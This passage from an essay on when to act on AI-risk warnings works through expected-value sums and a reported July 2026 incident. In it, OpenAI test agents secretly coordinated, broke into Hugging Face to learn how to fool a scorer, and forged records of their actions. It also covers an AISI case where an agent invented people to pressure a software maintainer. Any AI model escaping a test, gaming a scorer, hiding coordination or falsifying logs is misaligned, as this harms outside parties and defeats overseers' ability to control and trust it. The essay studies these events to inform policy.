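Here E means the average over what you might learn. Building this year is therefore better than waiting only if using the buildings a year earlier is worth more than 20. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts simply used the averages. He stresses that waiting has option value only if you will learn something and still be free to act on it.

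People on either side of the AI debate can use this argument, depending on which step they think is hard to reverse. Someone who thinks nobody could recall a very powerful AI system once it was running has a reason to delay building it, while someone who worries that strict rules would drive away researchers for good has a reason to delay the rules. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as well as the harms it prevents. Its example is fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to other uses. Choosing between acting and waiting therefore means comparing how far each would limit later options, and for how long.

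### What decides the case

With her other numbers fixed, the choice between acting and waiting depends on two shares. Let s be the share of catastrophes that a warning would precede, and e the share of the risk that the precaution would remove if she took it after the warning. In the example s is 87.5%, because 10.5 of her 12 points of risk lie in futures with a warning. Waiting costs her 3 for the precaution, on average, plus whatever part of the original 12 the late precaution fails to remove:

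cost of waiting = 3 + 12 × (1 − s × e)

She should wait if this is below 10, which requires s × e to be more than about 42%.

| Share of catastrophes with a warning first | Late precaution removes all the risk | Removes 75% | Removes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 4.5 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 7.8 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| 40% | 10.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 |

(Where the table gives 12.0, the late precaution would remove too little risk to justify its price, so she would never take it.)

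The second share, e, depends heavily on how long the precaution takes to put in place. If it takes two years, and 40% of the catastrophes that follow a warning come more than two years after it, then e is 40%. Two people who agree on every other credence can still disagree about whether to act now if one expects months between the warning and the catastrophe and the other expects a decade.

Acting early also costs less if she can stop. Suppose 4 of the 10 covers protection while the warning might still come, and the other 6 covers protection afterward. Starting today and stopping if no warning comes then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (4 + 2.1), or about 7.3.

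Or she can pay for preparation alone. Suppose that by spending 2 today, on drafting a law and training inspectors, she could have the rest of the precaution ready for 8 when the warning came, and it would then remove 90% of the risk. The expected cost is

2 + 0.3 × (8 + 3.5) + 0.7 × 2.1 = 6.95

Both plans beat acting in full today, and both beat waiting when the late precaution removes only 40%. People who argue about whether to "act now" often leave out these options.

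### The case against waiting for an alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is the best-known argument against waiting. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when they were coughing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

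Yudkowsky thinks the students in groups were afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is a surer sign of fire than a ringing alarm, since many alarms are false. But the alarm removes that fear, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Weaker evidence can therefore prompt action when stronger evidence does not. He predicts that every sign of approaching AGI will be like the smoke, because experts will always be able to explain it away.

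His historical cases suggest that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A reader's comment on the essay shows that a forecaster can be surprised like this without making a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If she needs five rolls to prepare and plans to start when the expected wait drops to five, she will never start, even though there is always a 23% chance that the 1 will come within five rolls.

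The essay is strongest against people who haven't said what they are waiting for. Yudkowsky compares them to someone who hears that aliens will land in thirty years, does nothing and has no schedule for when to begin. He also noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" often still planned to donate "next year" a year later. The woman in the example has named her warning, its probability and her response, so his argument bears on her only by giving her reasons to lower her estimates of s and e.

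One of those reasons is what he calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords won't become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of them. Suppose that even after a warning, there is only a 50% chance that the government takes the precaution. If the precaution would still work fully, waiting costs

0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 35) + 0.7 × 2.1 = 8.25

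That is still below 10, and would remain so unless the chance of a response fell under about 27%. However, a government that might ignore a warning will probably not act without one either, so for an ordinary citizen "act now" may mean campaigning for the precaution rather than taking it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any AI disaster that humanity survives to come from a system much weaker than the kind they fear most. Companies could then blame the criminals who misused it, or say that a smarter system would have refused to help. They also argue that the mere possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, but governments have mostly let it continue.

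One pandemic is limited evidence about how people would respond to AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to do it. They conclude that a shock helps people who have a plan ready. On its own, this example supports preparing now and acting on the warning.

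They want a halt to frontier AI development now because they think the danger is far greater than 12%. Someone who puts the danger at 90% and the chance of a warning at 30% would still put the danger at 86% or higher if the warning didn't come. She would take the precaution with or without the warning, so she gains nothing by waiting for it.

### Fixing the response in advance

Others accept that people respond badly to warnings and conclude that people should write down their response beforehand. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a pause in development or release if the protections aren't ready.

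His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" part, which he calls a tripwire, is a model whose advice could give someone without expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that this person would have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance would be above 10%. The "then" part is that the developer may release the model only in a way that reliably stops users from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't keep the model.

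People who disagree about how soon a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. If the response means a loss of 10 units, someone who gives the tripwire a 1% chance of being triggered expects to lose 0.1, while someone who gives it a 60% chance expects to lose 6, and each finds their expected loss acceptable.

Evaluators cannot directly test whether novices succeed in making a weapon. They instead use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and reason that a model that fails those would fail the real task too. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show a model approaching the tripwire. The buffer allows time for slow work such as improving security, and so raises e. In a follow-up paper that December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, he proposed six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

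Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large profits, and he thinks early ones may need an escape clause in case a less careful rival pulls ahead. He also thinks the method doesn't suit harms that build up through many small incidents. The worst danger may be one that nobody has thought of, although some protections, such as guarding models against theft, would help against many dangers at once. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a treaty that would make such commitments binding on states. One reader objected that the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to be able to stop there. This objection is strongest when the tests are unreliable or the buffer is short.

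People may also fail to keep their commitments when the time comes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour. It observes that AI models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and concludes that companies should pause. But people can have good reasons for dropping an old tripwire. Some once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When a computer beat the champion in 1997, Yudkowsky says, the main lesson was that chess was easier than they had thought. Anyone who drops a tripwire should be able to say what they have learned that makes the event weaker evidence than they once believed.

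### False alarms and late triggers

Other people want stronger evidence before governments impose costly rules. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that much more significant action may eventually be justified, but that this depends on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough knowledge of the danger to write rules that address it. This position is compatible with a high credence in H. It is also close to Karnofsky's if its supporters say what evidence would be enough. The AI news site Transformer noticed the resemblance when researchers proposed an "evidence-based" policy that would match specific responses to particular capabilities and demonstrated harms.

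The cost of a false alarm can be put into the example. Suppose the woman could use a milder kind of incident as her trigger. It has a 50% chance of occurring, would precede 95% of catastrophes, and would leave enough time for the precaution to work fully. In 1,000 futures the milder trigger would produce 386 false alarms, compared with 195 for her original warning. Her expected cost would be

0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 12 = 5.6

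If her original warning would come too late for the precaution to remove more than 40% of the risk, the milder trigger is much better, at 5.6 against 10.8. If the original warning would leave enough time, the extra false alarms are wasteful, because waiting for it would cost only 4.5. (The sum leaves out the chance that people stop responding after several false alarms, which would count against the milder trigger.)

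Several current laws often don't require companies to report an AI incident until it has caused harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined these reporting rules in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also requires harm in nearly all its categories of serious incident. The developer may see the theft but never learn what the thief did with the model, while the people who see the harm may not know about the theft. By the time anyone connects the two, it may be too late to prevent much of the harm. The only SB 53 trigger that Gomez and colleagues found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls.

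They propose eight criteria instead, applied in order. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the rules cover it. Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control then call for an immediate international response, even if no one has been hurt. They took this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. For everything else, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders or do permanent damage there, and whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

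Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. Ten cases are too few to show how often such triggers would cause false alarms, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

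A trigger is also useful only if someone can see that it has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually in the best position to see an incident before it does harm, and have the least incentive to report it. If the warning the woman is waiting for is an AI system's escape from a test network, and only the company running the test would know, then s depends partly on whether the company has to tell anyone. A law requiring the company to report escapes within a few days would make waiting safer, but only if she got it passed before the escape.

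## Judging a warning once it has come: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. People who had been waiting for a warning could now check whether their reaction was one that conservation of expected evidence allows.

### What the agents did

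On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack, which Hugging Face had reported five days earlier without knowing whose agents were responsible. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

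Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the automated scorer to reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

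OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the investigators' report, adds that agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. A team inside the company noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, a week after the worst of the attack.

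News outlets including Fortune (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) and Axios (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026) quickly called the incident a warning, and OpenAI used the term itself in August. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the July statement was publicity first and an admission of fault second. He may be right about the tone, but the investigators read the agents' own messages and reasoning, which leaves little doubt that the attack happened.

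### The argument over how far to update

Scott Alexander wrote in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the attack followed from two "priced-in facts": AIs had been finding strange ways to cheat on tests for years, and they had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. He still considered it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that he found it hard to understand people who had updated on it.

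Alexander's main example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who reportedly said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused training. (OpenAI's August account mentions delays to its most advanced training runs.) Alexander thought that someone who had read as much about AI risk as Altman should have expected exactly this. But we can't tell from Altman's remark whether, or how far, his credence in a catastrophe moved. People can be shaken by things they already believe, as Carlsmith's soldiers were. A pause doesn't require a higher credence either, because a company that finds a hole in its test environment has a reason to stop until the hole is fixed.

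The economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible updates in *The optimal Bayesian update?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which was a reason to worry more. But the defence, which used a Chinese AI model, seemed to have worked, and as far as anyone could tell nobody was harmed. He thought most people were ignoring these two reasons to worry less.

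Alexander replied that the defence hadn't worked. He said the agents got everything they wanted, and Hugging Face used the Chinese model only afterward, to analyze the records. OpenAI, by contrast, credited Hugging Face in its July statement with detecting and stopping the activity. But by then the agents had stolen passwords and keys from Hugging Face servers in four regions, so Cowen's second point isn't very reassuring.

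On the lack of harm, Alexander compared Cowen to a cancer patient whose first symptom is a mild cough, or a town resident who has seen only light rain from a hurricane's outermost cloud. He argued that neither should conclude the danger is small. Once they know it is real, they can judge how bad it is from what they already know about cancer or hurricanes.

The theorem supports Cowen on the direction of the update. If news of serious harm would have made you more worried, news that nobody was hurt must make you less worried than you were before you knew. Suppose you had heard only that the break-in had happened, and your credence in H was 15%. Suppose you also thought such a break-in had a 20% chance of doing serious harm if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false.

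| What you learn next | Probability | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| No serious harm | 88.5% | 13.6% |

So the good news should change the estimate by about a point and a half. On these figures, Alexander is right about the size of the change, because a first incident would probably be harmless whether or not a catastrophe was coming. But his comparisons assume that AI incidents will get worse, as doctors know untreated cancer tends to, and that is part of what he and Cowen disagree about.

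How much a near miss should reassure you depends on why nobody was hurt. If a safeguard stopped the harm and would stop it again, the lack of harm is good evidence of safety. But these agents were looking for information about a scorer, and they happened to look for it at a company that shares AI models. 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, points out that the damage might have been far greater if they had chosen a more critical and less secure target, and that nobody knows what a similar group of agents would do to a bank or a hospital. The lack of harm in July is therefore poor evidence about what would happen with a different target.

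Other people doubted that the incident revealed much about AI itself. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Alexander quotes, warned against concluding that current methods of making AI behave well don't work, because he suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied them to some of the models involved. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blamed a reckless experiment in which, in his view, OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed the restrictions and ran it with weak containment.

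Both are arguments that the incident was fairly probable even if H is false, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. But if the experiment was reckless, as Newport's explanation suggests, the company that ran it may be reckless with stronger systems too. Someone who accepts his account should therefore learn less from the incident about AI agents and more about the people in charge of them.

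### Whether anyone predicted it

Alexander's view that people's beliefs already accounted for the incident depends on what probability they had given it, and few seem to have published one. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that he had barely reacted to the incident because it was so easy to predict in general terms. A second commenter disagreed, asked to see his prediction, and knew of only one made in advance, in Seth Herd's post "A country of alien idiots in a datacenter". The first commenter conceded that he had not registered a prediction and gave Herd the credit.

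He still thought there had been clear precedents. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that it could escape a test environment. A month before the incident, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved, cheated on tests more than any other model it had measured. He wrote that the combination of escaping and cheating was only a matter of time. When the other commenter suggested that he predict the next embarrassment, he said he would make a list when he had a moment.

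The precedents were real, and there were others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that the agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the incident was new. Its list of precedents starts in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had automated 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The list also includes the mostly automated theft of hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government agencies, and the discovery on July 1 of what may be the first ransomware attacker run by an AI from start to finish.

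But Digital Spirits compiled the list in August, when it was already clear which earlier reports had mattered. In June, a reader would have had to pick them out from all the other AI news, including warnings that came to nothing.

Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who were told nothing did, and asking them to ignore what they knew didn't remove the effect. He and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their estimates. When students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability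 than they had.

This bias makes people update too little. Someone who gave the incident a 30% chance but remembers giving it 90% will think it can hardly raise her credence in H, when the incident could more than triple that credence.

Formal forecasts don't show how predictable the incident was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that closed on June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but a break-in that hurt nobody wouldn't count. *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about whether the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights. Its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%, but the question dates from after the incident.

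How predictable the incident was also depends on what information a person had. Someone at OpenAI who had read the agents' messages in late May could have given it a much higher probability than an outsider who had only published reports. An outsider could reasonably have thought it likely that some AI would soon hack something it shouldn't in order to pass a test, but it was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate in the hacking.

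### Working out the update

After an incident, you can work out how far to move in five steps.

1. Find the probability you gave this kind of incident before it happened.
2. Separate the kind of incident you expected from the features you didn't expect.
3. Estimate how probable the incident was if H is true and if H is false, and do the same for each important feature.
4. Treat the public response as a separate piece of evidence.
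5. Count a related incident only for what it adds to those you already know about.

For the first step, a written forecast is best. Without one, old messages or bets may show what you thought, and if they don't, you can use a range. It also helps to explain to yourself why July might have passed without any incident, because if that is easy, you probably hadn't put the chance of one at 90%.

Suppose Helen, Colin and Nina each had a credence of 1% in H at the start of July. Each had also written down the chance that, by the end of 2026, an AI would escape from a test and break into another company: 90% for Helen, 30% for Colin and 3% for Nina. Since P(H|E) can't exceed P(H)/P(E), the upper limit on P(H|E) is different for each of them.

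| | Helen | Colin | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the incident | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Largest possible rise | 1.11-fold | 3.3-fold | 33-fold |
| Highest possible credence in H | 1.1% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Probability of the incident if H is true | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| Credence in H after the incident | 1.06% | 1.5% | 2% |

The ceilings aren't recommendations. To reach 33%, Nina would have to think that an incident of this kind was certain to happen if AI was going to cause a catastrophe, and had only a 2% chance otherwise. More likely, she gave it 3% because she thought AI agents didn't behave like that, whatever the future held. The table has her thinking the incident twice as probable under H as it was overall, so her credence doubles. (A 33-fold rise is possible only for someone who starts at 3% or lower, since no credence can go above 100%.)

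The second step matters most for Helen, who may feel that she has nothing left to learn even though there could be a lot. Cotra (2026) was one of the three investigators and already knew about the break-in when she started, but in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she lists five things she was very wrong about.

- She had pictured a few agents getting out separately, or a single agent with helpers.
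- She had taken reports that agents left each other notes for a misunderstanding or an occasional accident.
- She had thought they wanted the answers to the test.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.
- They tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small forgeries.

Platformer describes a fresh round of alarm when these details came out in late August, more than a month after the first reports. People who had been unmoved in July because they had expected a break-in could be alarmed in August without contradicting themselves.

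Suppose all three forecasters count the cooperation as evidence for H. Given a break-in, they would have expected cooperation on this scale 20% of the time if H is true and 10% if it is false. This ratio of 2 to 1 raises Helen's probability of H from 1.06% to 2.1%, Colin's to 3.0% and Nina's to 3.9%. Helen's new figure is above the ceiling in her column because that ceiling was for a break-in of any kind. She had given a break-in by a large group of cooperating agents only about a 9% chance, so it could have raised her probability up to 11-fold. The news that nobody was harmed, at the ratio of 8 to 9 from the earlier example, lowers the three probabilities to 1.9%, 2.6% and 3.5%.

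The 2 to 1 figure is debatable. It is supported by the fact that nobody told these agents to cooperate, since a group of AI agents that took control from people would probably have to cooperate like this. But OpenAI traces the behaviour to causes that developers may be able to fix. It had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and it believes this behaviour carried over. The test also gave the agents no good way to give up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. If developers in a safe future would make the same mistakes and then correct them, this kind of cooperation isn't much evidence for H.

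Treating Cotra's surprises as independent would also overstate the evidence. At a factor of 2 each, five of them would multiply the odds by 32. But the agents cooperated, exchanged messages and forged records all to fool the scorer. Once you know about that purpose and the message board, the forgeries are much less surprising, so the factor for each surprise has to be estimated with the earlier ones taken as given. Some other details should lower the odds. The agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and they spent days attacking a company because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them.

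Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to AI taking control. She also expects that within six months of the report, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The first statement compares two kinds of behaviour, so you can't convert it into a 50% credence in H. The second is a dated forecast, so it is worth recording your own probability for it now.

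An incident can also change your probability for H indirectly, by changing your view of how fast AI is improving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely should put the overall chance at 6%. If the attack raises her probability of rapid progress to 60% and changes nothing else, she should raise the overall chance to 6.8%.

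### Surprise, or an earlier mistake

The incident doesn't prove that Nina's 3% was wrong, because events that deserve a 3% probability sometimes happen. She can check her reasoning by reading only what was public by July 1. If she would now say 20% based on that evidence, the 3% was a mistake, and she could have discovered it without the attack. Hindsight will push her new figure up, so she might ask a friend who missed the news to read the same reports.

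The most common mistake may be to forget that someone else could be right. Suppose Nina thought there was a 10% chance that Helen understood AI agents better than she did. Then she should have given the incident

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 3% = 11.7%

Nina treated her own view as certain when she wrote 3%. After the incident, the chance that Helen has the better understanding rises from 10% to 77% (9 of the 11.7 percentage points). But Helen expected such incidents and was no more worried about a catastrophe than Nina was, so adopting Helen's view of how agents behave gives Nina no reason, by itself, to raise her credence in H.

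*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal account of this kind of mistake. Its writer, who works at an AI safety organization, had put the chance of doom at 5–15% based on feeling, and had scoffed at the idea that an AI would decide to copy itself out of a laboratory during a test. After the attack, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default unless society responds. The writer admits that much of this had already been obvious to others in the field, and says the vividness of the incident removed a belief that had protected them emotionally.

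Most of that change seems to correct an earlier error, so the ceilings don't apply to it. They limit how far someone can move from a credence that already reflected what she knew. The writer also mentions some real news, such as how little OpenAI understood of what its agents were doing, which should be weighed like any other evidence. If you find an old mistake, you should also look for other forecasts that depended on it. If you had assumed that AI agents stay within the limits of their task, the same assumption may also affect your estimates for cyberattacks or for how closely companies can supervise their systems.

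### Related incidents

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found that agents in one of its own tests had attacked real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

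AISI points out that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not separate incidents. Someone who treated each action as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 would multiply her odds by about 32.

The British incident isn't independent of the one at Hugging Face either. In both cases the testers had switched off the filters against hacking, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible or seemed to be, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Suppose someone gives H a 20% chance and thinks that either incident alone would be twice as probable if H is true as if it is false. After the first incident she is at 33%. She now knows that agents under these conditions will attack outsiders, so she should expect to hear of another case whether or not H is true. If she gives a second case a 50% chance under H and 40% otherwise, the ratio is 1.25 and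 she should move to 38%, rather than the 50% she would reach by applying the first ratio again.

The second incident justifies that small rise for two reasons. The main model came from another company, so the problem isn't peculiar to OpenAI's training. An agent also deceived real people though nobody had told it to, to an extent that AISI hadn't anticipated. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out, so the case adds no evidence that AI can escape. One innocent explanation is that the model thought its targets were fictional. AISI wasn't yet certain how far that was true when it published its report, and the results of its early analysis were mixed.

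Some later reports also appeared because people had started looking. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases of its models getting into outside organizations' systems, the earliest from April. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that two of the organizations hadn't noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A cluster of reports in late July can therefore look like a sudden rise in bad behaviour when part of the increase in reports comes from more searching. But the April cases show that the absence of reports before July was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

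### The public response as evidence

H is a claim about what will happen, so it depends on what people do as well as on what AI can do. A strong response to a warning can lower your credence in H even while the warning itself raises it.

After the attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow the automation of AI research. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said the letter made him considerably more hopeful about an agreement between countries. Alexander calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points. Members of Congress proposed requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly, though Alexander thought it might be too soon to credit the attack for the good news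 from Washington.

A failure to respond is evidence too. Suppose that after the attack your estimate was 20%, and you thought there was a 30% chance of a strong response. If a strong response would lower your estimate to 16%, the absence of one should raise it to 21.7%.

The letter is also evidence about danger, since the people who signed it can see systems that outsiders can't. According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the large laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. An outsider who learns that many insiders are worried may have reason to raise her credence in H, but also reason to lower it because a slowdown has become more likely. Kokotajlo presumably already knew what many insiders thought, so he would be left mostly with the reason to lower his.

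But alarm can spread without anyone having changed their mind. *AI 185*, a weekly news roundup, describes people finally admitting in September that they thought AI might kill everyone, and many more doing so after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI labs of gambling with people's lives. If they had believed this for years, the attack didn't convince them, and their statements are evidence of what they had concluded from other evidence, not of how strong a warning the attack was. If the attack itself persuaded them, treating their alarm as further evidence would count the attack twice.

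The size of the response is also a poor guide to how much there was to learn. Digital Spirits suggests that the incident got so much attention partly because the laboratories stressed its importance. The details of the Mexican breach came from little-known security firms, and few people noticed. Someone who first heard about that breach in August should update on it then, even though it is old news.

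### Surveys before and after

No published survey or series of forecasts seems to cover the same people's views on AI catastrophe both shortly before the attack and after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey would be a good baseline, because it closed about four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults about their attitudes to AI between June 16 and July 19, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Neither organization appears to have published a later round.

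Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That period includes the attack, but also nearly two years of other news, and anger isn't a credence in H. A new survey would also have trouble isolating the attack's effect, because Coxon's resignation and several new models have followed it. It could still ask the experts who answered in the spring for their current estimates and the probabilities they remember giving then. Comparing the remembered probabilities with the recorded ones would show how much hindsight had changed the experts' memories.
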